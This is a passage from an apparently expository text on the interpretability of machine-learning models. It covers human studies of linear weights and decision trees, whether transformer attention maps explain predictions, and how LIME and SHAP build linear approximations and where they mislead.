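In *Rules or Weights*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) trained a small neural network to classify wines as high or low quality and, separately, mushrooms as poisonous or edible, using six attributes for each. Participants did not see the network's internal workings. Some saw the weights of a global surrogate, a logistic regression that imitated the network over all inputs. Others saw a decision tree, a flowchart that compares one attribute at a time with a cut-off until it reaches an answer. A third group saw one of the two, chosen at random on each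 trial.

The 340 participants first predicted the network's answer in 40 trials, with feedback after each. In 40 more trials, they had to change one attribute to flip the network's answer. The explanation was on the screen for about half of the trials. The researchers replaced the labels with "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that knowing about mushrooms wouldn't help, and they made the two answers equally common. Both surrogates agreed with the network on 90% of the test cases, so in the prediction trials guessing would score 50% and reading the weights perfectly would score 90%.

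Rawshan and colleagues had earlier asked 24 students to think aloud while they worked, to find out how people use weights. Some used *approximate calculation*, multiplying the bigger weights by their attributes, skipping the small ones, and estimating whether the total was above or below zero. This works unless the total is close to zero, and one student found the exact arithmetic too complicated in those cases.

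Others remembered only the direction of each attribute's effect and did no multiplication. They looked at bars showing whether each value was high or low and went with their overall impression. For example, if alcohol is high and acidity from vinegar is low, the wine is probably Type 2. The researchers call this strategy *feature attribution*, although here the scores exist only in the person's head. As they received feedback, these people adjusted their sense of how important each attribute was.

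Students can use both strategies backwards when the task is to flip the answer. In *inverse calculation*, a student works out how far the total is from zero and divides by the weight of one attribute. One student had a total of 290 and a weight of 90 on a mushroom's height, and concluded that the height had to fall by a little over 3. In *inverse feature attribution*, students skip the division. They pick an attribute that seems to matter a lot and change it until they feel the answer should flip. A few students repeated whatever change they had made before, which is quick but often fails on a new case.

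Participants in the larger study may not have come up with their strategies entirely on their own. The tutorial for the weights described a possible shortcut, which was to focus on attributes that usually make large contributions.

Neither kind of explanation won everywhere:

| Test | Weights | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Wine, predicting the network, explanation hidden | 72.3% | 63.9% |
| Mushrooms, predicting the network, explanation on screen | 65.6% | 78.7% |
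| Wine, flipping the network's answer | 43.6% | 26.8% |

People with the decision tree did worse when it was hidden. Their accuracy fell from 78.7% to 63.9% on mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% on wine. People with weights did about as well whether or not they could see them. Rawshan and colleagues conclude that weights are easier to internalize, which is plausible because a few directions are easier to remember than a set of branches and cut-offs. A pilot for the apartment experiments also suggests this: participants who had been using the two-feature formula began to make first guesses closer to the model's prediction before seeing it.

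But participants saw the network's answer after every prediction trial, so some may have learned the pattern from this feedback and paid little attention to the weights. Hiding the weights would then also make no difference. The study had no group that never received an explanation, so it can't show how much the weights helped.

Rawshan and colleagues give two likely causes for the advantage of rules on the mushroom data. These data are less linear than the wine data, and the mushroom tree was slightly smaller, with two fewer end points. A poor fit to the network can't fully explain the advantage, since both surrogates matched the network equally often on the test cases. People who were forming a sense of each attribute's influence may have found it harder to reconcile with the feedback when that influence kept changing.

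### When the arithmetic isn't worth doing

Rawshan and colleagues also built a computer model of their participants, with limited memory, noisy judgment and a penalty for taking time, and fitted it to each person's answers. The model closely reproduced the average accuracy in the prediction trials. They could also use it to estimate how well each strategy worked, which they could not have done from the answers alone.

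On wine, the simulated participants were right 73% of the time with feature attribution and 48% with approximate calculation, which is no better than chance. On mushrooms the order reversed, with 53% for feature attribution and 63% for approximate calculation. The researchers put this down to the size of the numbers, which made the mental arithmetic harder for wine. These percentages come from a simulation, so they deserve some caution. Still, they raise a problem for the usual case for linear models, which rests on a person being able to carry out the exact calculation. People may have done better on wine because they didn't attempt it.

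The simulation also helps explain the low scores for flipping the network's answer. When simulated participants used inverse calculation on mushrooms with the weights on the screen, about 70% of their changes flipped the logistic regression's answer, but only 49% flipped the network's. They used the formula correctly, but the network did not follow it. The surrogates matched the network on 90% of the original cases, but they were not guaranteed to match it after an attribute changed. This gap would not exist if the weights had come from the model that made the decision.

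The same problem explains much of the rules' poor results on wine. When simulated participants saw the tree and moved an attribute across one of its cut-offs, they changed the tree's answer 61% of the time but the network's only 33%. The gap between 43.6% and 26.8% in the table therefore partly reflects how well each surrogate tracked the network, so not all of it is evidence that people understand weights better than rules.

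Rawshan and colleagues gave some participants three non-zero weights and others all six, and found no significant difference in accuracy. This result differs from those of the apartment studies, perhaps because of the task. People choosing between two types need only the sign of the total and can usually ignore the small weights, but people naming a price also need its size, so every term they skip adds to the error.

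All these scores come from people who passed a short comprehension test after the tutorial. Rawshan and colleagues excluded about 300 others who failed it, nearly half of everyone who took it. The test covered the screen layout and the decision tree as well as the weights, so not all of those people misunderstood the weights. But the questions were basic, such as whether a positive total means Type 2. A company that showed the same weights to its customers could not exclude the ones who misread them.

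### What slows people down

An explanation can be complicated in ways other than its number of features. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) compared several kinds of complexity using decision sets, which are lists of independent if-then rules. They varied the length of the list, the number of new concepts a reader had to learn, and how often the same terms were repeated. The rules described the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew.

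Introducing new concepts slowed people down the most. It could add about 20 seconds to an answer, compared with about 10 seconds for extra length and a few seconds at most for repeated terms. Lage and colleagues were surprised to find that people were slower when a new concept had its own name and definition than when it was spelled out inside the rule each time. People generally took longer to answer questions about what would happen after a change in the input than to make a plain prediction, and they got more of those questions wrong.

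None of the three kinds of complexity had a clear effect on accuracy. Participants were told to put accuracy first and speed second, so complexity probably slowed them down instead. The sample was also selective, because more than half of the 900 recruits were excluded, most for failing the practice questions and a few for taking too long over an answer.

Decision sets are not linear models, so the measured times don't carry over directly. But a list of weights can also contain new concepts, such as the logarithm of a review's length or a TF-IDF score. If new concepts slow people down here too, an engineer who replaces twenty plain features with five invented ones shortens the list but may make it slower to use.

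### Reading more than is there

People can also understand an explanation correctly and then draw conclusions that it doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues looked for this with 200 participants in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. Half saw explanations of a logistic regression and half saw explanations of a decision tree, both predicting a person's risk of a chronic disease. Because both models are transparent, the researchers could make sure that every explanation was faithful, so any misunderstanding had to come from the reader or the format.

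Each participant saw four kinds of explanation: a bar chart of feature importance, a picture of how the prediction changes with two of the features, a sentence describing a change that would alter the result, and the model itself, which for the logistic regression meant its equation and a table of weights. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to tell whether one statement was true or false, but not the other.

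The bar chart for the logistic regression used the absolute values of the weights, so it did not show whether a higher body-mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk. The table of weights did show this, because it included the signs.

Xuan and colleagues found that the bar chart and the picture were the easiest to understand but also the most likely to mislead. The model itself was harder to understand, but people read less into it. People who read too much into an explanation were also more confident than those who saw its limits. Anyone presenting a linear model to the public therefore has to choose between a complete version that is harder to understand and an easier one whose gaps people tend to fill in themselves.

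### Where weights are usable

People can read a linear model's weights, but only under conditions that defenders of this claim seldom state. When people had to predict a number, seeing two weights helped, but seeing eight was worse than seeing none. They chose between two classes about as well with six weights as with three. No single limit on the number of weights therefore suits every task, and a designer has to test the list on the task at hand. The cases should also be ordinary ones. If the weights belong to a surrogate for a deep network, the network has to behave roughly linearly, including on the cases people create when they ask "what if".

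Ordinary cases are the hardest of these to guarantee, because nobody knows in advance which inputs will be unusual, like the apartment with three bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the weights until a user asks for them, but they did not test this. It would suit an auditor, who has a reason to ask and time to look for problems. A user in a hurry would see only the prediction. In these experiments, people who saw only the prediction did no worse on ordinary apartments, and better on unusual ones, than people who also saw the weights.

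## Attention maps as explanations

The price formula in the apartment experiments was hard to use, but it was the whole model. Many deep networks for text also compute a number for every word, called an attention weight, and an attention map displays these numbers, usually as shading over the text. The map takes little extra computation because the network already computes the weights, and it looks much like a list of linear weights. But the network uses these numbers differently from how a linear model uses its weights, and researchers have disagreed for some years about whether they explain anything.

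### How attention works

BERT and today's large language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks) and keeps a list of numbers, or vector, for each one. Attention updates each token's vector with information from the other tokens. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, set out the calculation. The network first turns every vector into three new ones, called the query, the key and the value, using matrices that it learned in training. It then updates a token in three steps:

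1. It compares the token's query with every token's key by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products. It divides each total by the square root of the number of entries. This gives one score, s, per token.
2. It converts the scores into attention weights with the softmax function, α_j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_n)). The weights are all positive and add up to one.
3. It multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds the results, giving α_1v_1 + … + α_nv_n.

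Suppose the last layer of a tiny network does this for the review "Not boring." Each value is a single number to keep the arithmetic short, and a positive total means a positive review.

| Token | Score | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not | 1 | 0.24 | +4 | +0.96 |
| boring | 2 | 0.67 | −1 | −0.67 |
| . | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

The total is about +0.3, so the network classifies the review as positive. An attention map shows only the third column. A reader would see "boring" in the darkest shade and might well guess "negative".

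The map leaves out the sign of the values. If the two values were −4 and +1, the network would classify the review as negative, but the map would look exactly the same. The map also leaves out their size, so it doesn't show that "not" affects the total more than "boring" does, despite having about a third of the weight. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives a more extreme case where a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 20 adds twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1.

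The map also doesn't show how earlier layers mixed the words. "Not" can have a positive value here because a previous layer has already combined it with "boring", so the vector in that position no longer represents a single word. BERT's standard version has 12 layers, each with 12 attention calculations, or heads. That makes 144 maps for one sentence, and designers usually display one layer or an average.

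A linear film-review classifier that gives "boring" a weight of −2.5 uses that weight in every review, and the sign shows which way the word pushes the prediction. Attention weights have no such sign, and the network recomputes them for every text. Because they must add up to one, deleting one word from a review can raise the weights of the words that remain.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested how much it matters that attention maps leave out the value vectors in BERT. They ran 992 Wikipedia passages through the network and measured the length of each weighted vector, αv, after the layer's final matrix multiplication. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT gives very large weights to commas, full stops and the marker that separates two passages. Kobayashi and colleagues found that these tokens contribute little, because their vectors are short before weighting. For the separator, weight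 and unweighted length had a rank correlation of −0.69 (−1 would mean exactly opposite orders), so the two largely cancelled out. Attention maps therefore make these tokens look more important than they are. The network seems to put weight on them when a head has nothing useful to collect.

### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019) started the dispute with *Attention is not Explanation*. They said that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested both conditions on recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and then apply a single layer of attention. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles and finding diagnoses in hospital records.

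For the first test, Jain and Wallace compared attention with gradients (how fast the output changes as an input changes) and with the effect of deleting each word. On IMDb film reviews, attention's rank correlation averaged 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with deletion. When the task was to tell hockey posts from baseball posts, both correlations were below 0.15. Gradients and deletion usually agreed better with each other than attention did with either. Jain and Wallace did not treat gradients or deletion as the truth, and they admitted that many irrelevant words could lower the correlations.

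In the second test, they kept the rest of the trained network fixed and changed its attention weights. Shuffling the weights at random often had little effect on the output. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. One reviewer had called a film a waste of time, and the network gave the review a 1% probability of being positive, with most of its attention on "waste". With the attention on "was" instead, the output was still 1%. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words can't both be responsible, so a map that highlights "waste" is misleading.

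However, when the network had detected diabetes in a patient's record, changing the attention did change the prediction, probably because a few words in the record are enough to identify the disease.

### What the reply established

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but criticized the second test. A network computes its attention weights using parameters learned together with all its others. Jain and Wallace cut that connection and searched for new weights separately for each text. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so, unsurprisingly, many sets of weights produce it.

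The same can be done with a linear model. Swapping the weights of "great" and "enjoyable" in the film-review classifier leaves the sum for "Great cast, enjoyable music, boring plot" at 1.2, but this doesn't show that the original weights misdescribe the model. So finding other weights that give the same output for one input isn't enough to discredit an explanation.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. They first made all the attention weights equal and retrained the network, which did almost as well as before on both news tasks. They dropped those tasks, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They then retrained the original network from different random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. It hardly varied on short film-review sentences but varied a lot on records of patients without diabetes, which made the alternatives that Jain and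 Wallace had found in those records less impressive.

In the third test, they took a simpler model that looks at each word without its neighbours and forced it to use attention weights from elsewhere. One set of weights came from the fourth test, in which they trained a complete second network, an "adversary", to give the same predictions as the first with attention as different as possible. The table shows the simple model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive labels that are right.

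| Attention weights given to the simple model | IMDb reviews | Diabetes records |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.888 | 0.699 |
| From the original network | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| From the adversary | 0.700 | 0.503 |

The original weights were clearly not arbitrary, since they helped a model other than the one that produced them. But the information they transferred was about the task. A map can mark the words that matter for the true label without marking the words that influenced this particular network's output, which a faithful explanation must do.

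The adversary is better evidence for Jain and Wallace's claim. It matched the original network's accuracy on IMDb with substantially different attention, although the difference was smaller than for the weights found separately for each review. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that this should worry anyone who expects an attention map to give the one true explanation. But the adversary is another network and may reach the same answers for different reasons, so each map might correctly explain its own network.

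### Removing what the network attends to

The objections about invented weights hardly apply to the test that Serrano and Smith (2019) ran in *Is Attention Interpretable?* They took networks that sort texts into five or ten classes, set the largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to one, and checked whether the decision changed.

The most attended item usually mattered more than a random one. But in the main version of the network, which applies its last layer of attention to whole sentences, neither removal changed the decision in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset. Most of these texts had ten sentences or fewer. Part of the reason may be harmless. If three sentences of a question are about football, deleting one leaves the topic clear.

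Serrano and Smith therefore kept removing items, highest weight first, until the decision changed. They repeated this with the items ranked by gradient. A good ranking should change the decision after few removals. Attention did better than a random order, but in every network that mixed context into its word vectors, the number of texts where gradients needed fewer removals was at least 1.6 times the number where attention did. When attention covered hundreds of words, they often had to remove a large share of them, far more than the few dark patches on a map would suggest.

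They also built networks that did not mix information between words before the attention layer. Decisions in these networks changed after far fewer removals, and attention did about as well as gradients or better. Jain and Wallace had found the same pattern. When they replaced the recurrent part of their network with one that handled each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients on IMDb rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. So attention maps are most trustworthy in networks that lack much of what distinguishes deep networks from linear models.

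Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that whether attention explains a network's output depends on whether an explanation must be faithful or only plausible, meaning convincing to a person. But someone who wants to predict or correct a network needs a faithful explanation, one that reflects what the network computes. By that standard, the removal results are evidence against raw attention as an explanation in the networks tested, whoever is right about alternative weights.

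### Attention in current language models

All three of those studies used small recurrent networks with one or two attention maps. Language models today have hundreds or thousands of heads, and much of their attention goes to the first token of a text, whatever it is, even though no reader would choose it as important. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that this keeps the vectors from blending together too much. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) reports that early tokens attract high weights while their value vectors stay short, much like the separator in BERT. But *BOS Summary* (2026) cites newer analysis suggesting that the first token does carry information about the whole input. A user can't tell from an attention map whether the weight on the first token reflects such information.

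In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a bonus to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in four language models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. This raised the attention on nearby tokens of these kinds by 16% to 24%. Two models behaved as before, one seemed to get slightly worse, and in the fourth the gains and losses roughly cancelled. Yet in that fourth model, deleting prepositions usually did more damage than deleting other words. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such words matter through what their vectors contain, and that average attention is "descriptive rather than prescriptive". However, the intervention was gentle. In one model the average attention weight rose only from 0.0112 to 0.0139, and they didn't confirm the increase at the longer distances where they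 looked for an effect.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) provides more favourable evidence. It looks for the parts of a document that a model used in its answer, counting a passage as used if deleting it makes the answer much less likely. Averaging the attention of all heads predicted this quite badly for some models, including Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. In one example, the model had to name the shortest field goal in an American football report. One head gave high weights to the three distances the model mentioned, other heads gave high weights to unrelated words, and the average was highest on a seemingly arbitrary token.

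So they gave each head its own coefficient. They fitted the coefficients on 2,000 examples by deleting random parts of each text 32 times and recording how the answer's probability changed. The combined score predicted the effects of deletions on new texts about as well as methods that need many deletions for each new text. The score also worked for a DeepSeek reasoning model. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to images, using the 1,152 heads of a typical model as features.

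The method Cohen-Wang and colleagues used is a linear model whose features are attention weights. It shows that attention contains usable information about influence. This doesn't make an ordinary attention map a reliable explanation, because they could extract that information only after learning from thousands of deletions which heads to rely on.

Other researchers have tried to correct the map mathematically. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) removes the part of the weights that has no effect on the mixed vectors, so two sets of weights that produce the same vectors give the same map. This partly answers Jain and Wallace, whose alternative weights only had to match the final prediction and could produce different intermediate vectors. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), two other corrections have become standard for transformers. Attention rollout multiplies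 the attention matrices of successive layers, which accounts for earlier mixing but still ignores the values. Relevance propagation passes the class score backwards through the whole network and keeps the total constant at each layer.

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) multiply attention by the values and by the gradient of the output, which adds most of the information missing from the raw attention map. Their formula then replaces every negative result with zero, so a reader would still not see which words counted against the answer.

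### What people do with the maps

The best tests with people come from visual question answering, in which a network answers a written question about a photograph. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) recruited 280 online workers. Some predicted whether the network would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. Each worker saw one question paired with 100 images, 50 for practice and 50 for the test.

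Attention maps made no significant difference to either task, whether people saw them during practice, during the test or throughout. But telling people after each practice image what the network had done raised their accuracy at predicting success or failure from 63% to about 76%, and at predicting the exact answer from 21% to 51%. They learned, for instance, that the network was bad at counting and tended to say "no" when asked if it was raining. Chandrasekaran and colleagues mention that when they tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

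Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, repeated the success-or-failure test with a transformer and examined why the maps fail. People correctly predicted whether the network would succeed 57.2% of the time without a map and 56.9% with one. They tended to expect a correct answer when the map covered the part of the image they considered relevant. This rule was unreliable because the network could look in the right place and still make a mistake. For example, when asked what kind of truck was in a picture, it could attend to the truck and still answer "pickup" for a dump truck.

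Accuracy reached 60% when Ray and colleagues showed people improved attention maps together with an "error map" of regions likely to cause mistakes. A second network, trained to predict the first one's failures, produced the error map. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the error map gave people information about the model's errors that attention maps had not.

Both of these studies used images, although Lai, Liu and Tan included BERT's attention in their work on fake hotel reviews. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025), five medical experts each sorted 200 medical research abstracts by type of study. A transformer suggested a label and highlighted words by their attention in its last layer. The experts rated the highlights no higher than about 3 out of 5 for helpfulness, but rated the model's stated probability above 4.

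The ratings also depended on how the weights were drawn. On systematic reviews, shaded backgrounds scored 2.58 and bars under the words scored 1.75, though both showed the same kind of weights. The experts felt less hurried and less mentally taxed with shading than with plain text, but thought they performed best with plain text. With only five people, whose answers varied widely, these differences in workload could easily be chance. Carvallo and colleagues measured the experts' opinions of the maps, so their results don't show whether anyone sorted the abstracts more accurately or faster.

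### Attention and the human eye

Researchers have also compared attention with the words people look at. For judging sentiment, *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (2022) found that the words picked out by a network's attention and by readers' eye movements overlapped by about 50% in one dataset and 40% in another, which is more than chance. *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* (2025) reviews similar comparisons for BERT, GPT and T5 models, where agreement varies with the layer, the measure and the task. *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code* (2026) reports that programmers reading code spend little time on the names of the methods the code calls, yet neural models usually give those names high attention.

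Close agreement with human gaze doesn't make an attention map faithful, because faithfulness depends only on how the map relates to the network. Suppose a film-review network has learned that one harsh critic always signs off with "Yours, J.", and it labels reviews negative when it finds that signature. A faithful map would highlight the signature. Human readers would look at "dull" and "clumsy", so a map that resembled their gaze would hide the fault that a user most needs to see. Gaze is also an imperfect record of human reasons, because people look longer at long or unfamiliar words.

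An attention map's resemblance to human attention could be useful if it separated right answers from wrong ones. *Understanding More about Human and Machine Attention in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) offers some evidence that it might, since networks that identified fine-grained categories of objects did better when their attention was closer to people's. Within a single network, however, Ray and colleagues found that the average correlation between the network's map and human attention was almost the same for right answers (0.32) as for wrong ones (0.31).

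They then trained a separate module to produce attention maps that resembled human ones. The correlation with human maps rose to 0.57 for right answers and 0.54 for wrong ones. People who judge a network by whether it attended to the right place would find these maps more reassuring, whether the answer was right or wrong.

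## LIME and other linear approximations of deep networks

Unlike an attention map, which displays numbers from inside a network, LIME uses only the network's inputs and outputs. It deletes parts of the input, records how the output changes, and fits a small linear model to the results. The linear model's weights only approximate the network, and it is less clear how good the approximation is and whether people can still use it.

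### How LIME builds an explanation

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to explain any model that returns an output for an input, even if nobody can look inside it. To explain why a network classified a review as positive, the program goes through five steps:

1. It lists the distinct words in the review. A row of ones and zeros can then describe any shortened version, with a 1 for each word that remains.
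2. It makes thousands of shortened versions by deleting words at random.
3. It runs each version through the network and records the probability of "positive".
4. It weights each version by its closeness to the original, using π(z) = e^(−D²/σ²). D is the distance between the two texts, and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows.
5. It picks a small number of words, K, with the lasso, and fits a linear model to the recorded probabilities using only those words. Versions with more weight count for more.

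Formally, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimizes

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f(z) is the network's output for version z. The sum measures how badly g imitates the network near the original text. Ω(g) is a penalty on complexity, which for text is zero up to K words and infinite beyond that.

For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words. Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out that this method can't explain a network that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because no single patch contains the tone. They also warned that there may be no faithful linear model if the network is highly nonlinear even close to the input.

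### Two words that interact

Suppose a network gives "good" a 0.9 probability of being positive, "not good" 0.1, "not" alone 0.3, and a text with neither word 0.5. To explain "not good", LIME has an intercept and one weight for each word. If all four versions count equally, the best fit is

0.65 + 0.1 × good − 0.5 × not

| Version | Network | Equal weights | Closer versions count more |
|---|---|---|---|
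| not good | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| good | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| not | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| neither | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.90 |

With equal weights, the fit misses every case by 0.15 but still accounts for about 74% of the variation in the four outputs. The +0.1 beside "good" is an average of two opposite effects, since the word adds 0.4 on its own and subtracts 0.2 after "not". A reader who sees the +0.1 will expect deleting "good" from "not good" to lower the probability, but the deletion raises it from 0.1 to 0.3.

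The last column weights the texts by closeness, giving "not good" a weight of 1, each single word 0.5 and the empty text 0.1. "Good" now gets −0.08 and "not" gets −0.68, so both signs are right for "not good", but the fit is far off for the empty text. If LIME ignored the empty text, "good" would get −0.2 and "not" −0.8, which are exactly their effects in "not good". The sign for "good" therefore depends on the kernel width, a setting that most readers never see.

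### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, another way to divide a prediction among its features. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It adds the features one at a time, measures how much each one changes the output, and averages these changes over every possible order.

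The network outputs 0.5 for the empty text. Adding "good" and then "not" changes the output by +0.4 and then −0.8. In the other order, "not" changes it by −0.2 and "good" by −0.2. Averaging over the two orders gives "good" a weight of +0.1 and "not" a weight of −0.5. These happen to be the same weights as in the equally weighted fit, but added to a starting point of 0.5 they give 0.1, the network's output for "not good". For either word alone, the result is off by 0.3. In practice the starting point is usually the model's average prediction, and SHAP averages over possible values of a missing feature instead of deleting it.

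Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only feature scores that satisfy three conditions. The scores must add up to the prediction, absent features must get zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features. They also showed that a regression like LIME's produces Shapley values if it weights the altered versions of the input differently. LIME and SHAP explanations are both linear functions of which features are present.

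Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide the credit in simple stories, and found that their answers agreed with SHAP much more than with LIME. In one story, a patient's sickness score was 5 with only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, SHAP gives each symptom +1. That may well be a fair split, but someone who saw only the two SHAP values would expect curing the cough to lower the score from 2 to 1, when it would actually raise it to 5. The participants already knew the rule, so the study doesn't show that SHAP values can teach people a rule they don't know.

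### Explanations that change or disagree

Because LIME deletes words at random, two runs on the same input can give different explanations. *Regional Explanations* (2026) lists this among several weaknesses. It also lists the difficulty of choosing the kernel width when there are many features, and the fact that the usual sampling ignores how features depend on each other. For example, LIME could test a model of apartment prices on a five-bedroom home of 30 square metres, which is unlike any home in the model's training data.

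A more flexible surrogate can follow the model more closely. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) fitted curved functions to samples near the decision boundary, where the model switches from one class to another. On data about diabetes and wine, the errors were smaller and varied less than those of LIME at its default kernel width. But a curve has no single weight per feature, so it can't provide the simple list of weights that makes LIME attractive.

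Ribeiro and colleagues suggested telling users how well the linear model fits the altered versions. This would expose some bad explanations but not all. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested what happens when an engineer groups a numerical feature into ranges. LIME's scores changed while its measure of local fit stayed almost constant, so checking the fit would not have alerted a user to the change.

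Explanation methods can also disagree about the same model. In a credit-risk study, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), LIME and SHAP shared eight of their top ten features but ranked them differently. LIME's most important feature, whether the borrower owned a home, was eleventh under SHAP. Among practitioners interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% had run into such conflicts in their daily work, and they had no principled way to settle them.

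Two methods can conflict even when both work correctly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that disagreement is informative only if the methods share the same baseline and the same way of altering inputs, and many popular pairs do not. The scores of +0.1, −0.08 and −0.2 for "good" were all calculated correctly, but they measure different things, and the usual display doesn't show what each one measures.

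### What separates LIME from a true linear model

A LIME explanation is a linear model, so it should be about as easy or hard to use as a short list of weights from an actual linear model. Unlike those weights, it only approximates the model it explains, and only near one input.

The kernel width matters because the network is not linear. If a model were a weighted sum of the words present, and LIME could use all the words, the fit would recover the true weights with any kernel width. Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME could identify the features used by known models, which were small logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten features per review. LIME found more than 90% of those features. Later controlled tests of faithfulness also explain models whose workings are already known. However, finding the right words is easier than getting their weights right, and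 the networks that most need explaining are further from linear than these small models.

LIME's list also covers only words already in the text. The list for "not good" has no entry for "boring", so readers can't use it to predict the effect of adding that word, as they could with the film-review classifier's weights.

### Must the explanation be wrong?

Rudin's best example of a misleading explanation is a linear model of COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted the linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a linear model could give race a weight to make up for fitting their effects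 poorly. She proposes calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. She also notes that they require people to troubleshoot both the original model and the approximation.

Rudin argues that a perfect explanation of a model would be the model itself. This only shows that no short explanation can answer every question about a network; a short explanation may still answer one question correctly. The weight of −0.8 on "not" describes exactly what "not" does in "not good", but it is wrong when a reader applies it to another text. Rudin's more serious point is that the reader can't tell when that happens.

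*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) accepts that such explanations don't reproduce a model's reasoning but defends them anyway. Doctors' accounts of their own judgments often don't match how they reached them, yet colleagues still rely on those accounts. Scientists also learn from idealized models that are literally false. On this view, a doctor needs a functional understanding of the system, such as being able to predict how its output would change with a different input. Hatherley and colleagues cite one study in which people got better at making such predictions, and another in which radiologists' accuracy at finding lung lesions rose by 4.7 percentage points when the system highlighted parts of the X-ray.

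The radiology study measured task accuracy with highlighted images rather than lists of weights, and it compared a black box that has explanations with one that doesn't. Rudin would instead replace the black box with a readable model. She reports that three short rules using age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. The defence is a good reason to add explanations where no readable model performs as well, but it doesn't justify keeping the black box where one does.

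Hatherley and colleagues also concede that a justification can be good without being the real reason. They describe a manager who cites cost when rejecting a proposal but is really worried about losing influence. Finding the money would not change the manager's mind. An unfaithful explanation of a network has the same defect, because a user who acts on it may find that the output doesn't change, or changes in the opposite direction.

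### Catching a bad classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues ran three experiments with people. The first two used online posts about Christianity and atheism, which a classifier could sort using words unrelated to either topic. The word "Posting", from the message headers, appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A classifier trained on the raw posts was right 94.0% of the time on similar posts but 57.3% of the time on websites about religion. A second classifier, trained after the researchers removed many of the misleading words, scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the websites.

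Online workers saw both classifiers' explanations for a few posts and had to choose which would do better in the real world. Most chose correctly, even though the other classifier was more accurate on the posts. In another experiment, workers deleted words that seemed irrelevant to religion. After three rounds of about four minutes each, the retrained classifiers did much better on the websites.

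In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without and then with LIME's explanations. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. No group saw the pictures twice without explanations, so the second look may account for part of the change.

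These are good results for error detection, but the explanations didn't have to be very accurate to produce them. Someone who sees "Posting" or a patch of snow near the top of the list can tell that something is wrong, even if its weight is off by half. The participants could also check the explanations against what they already knew about religion and wolves. One classifier was an SVM with a curved boundary, and the other was a logistic regression that took its features from a network, so neither was a deep network from end to end. Researchers later applied LIME to BERT in experiments on fake hotel reviews.

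### Predicting what the network will do

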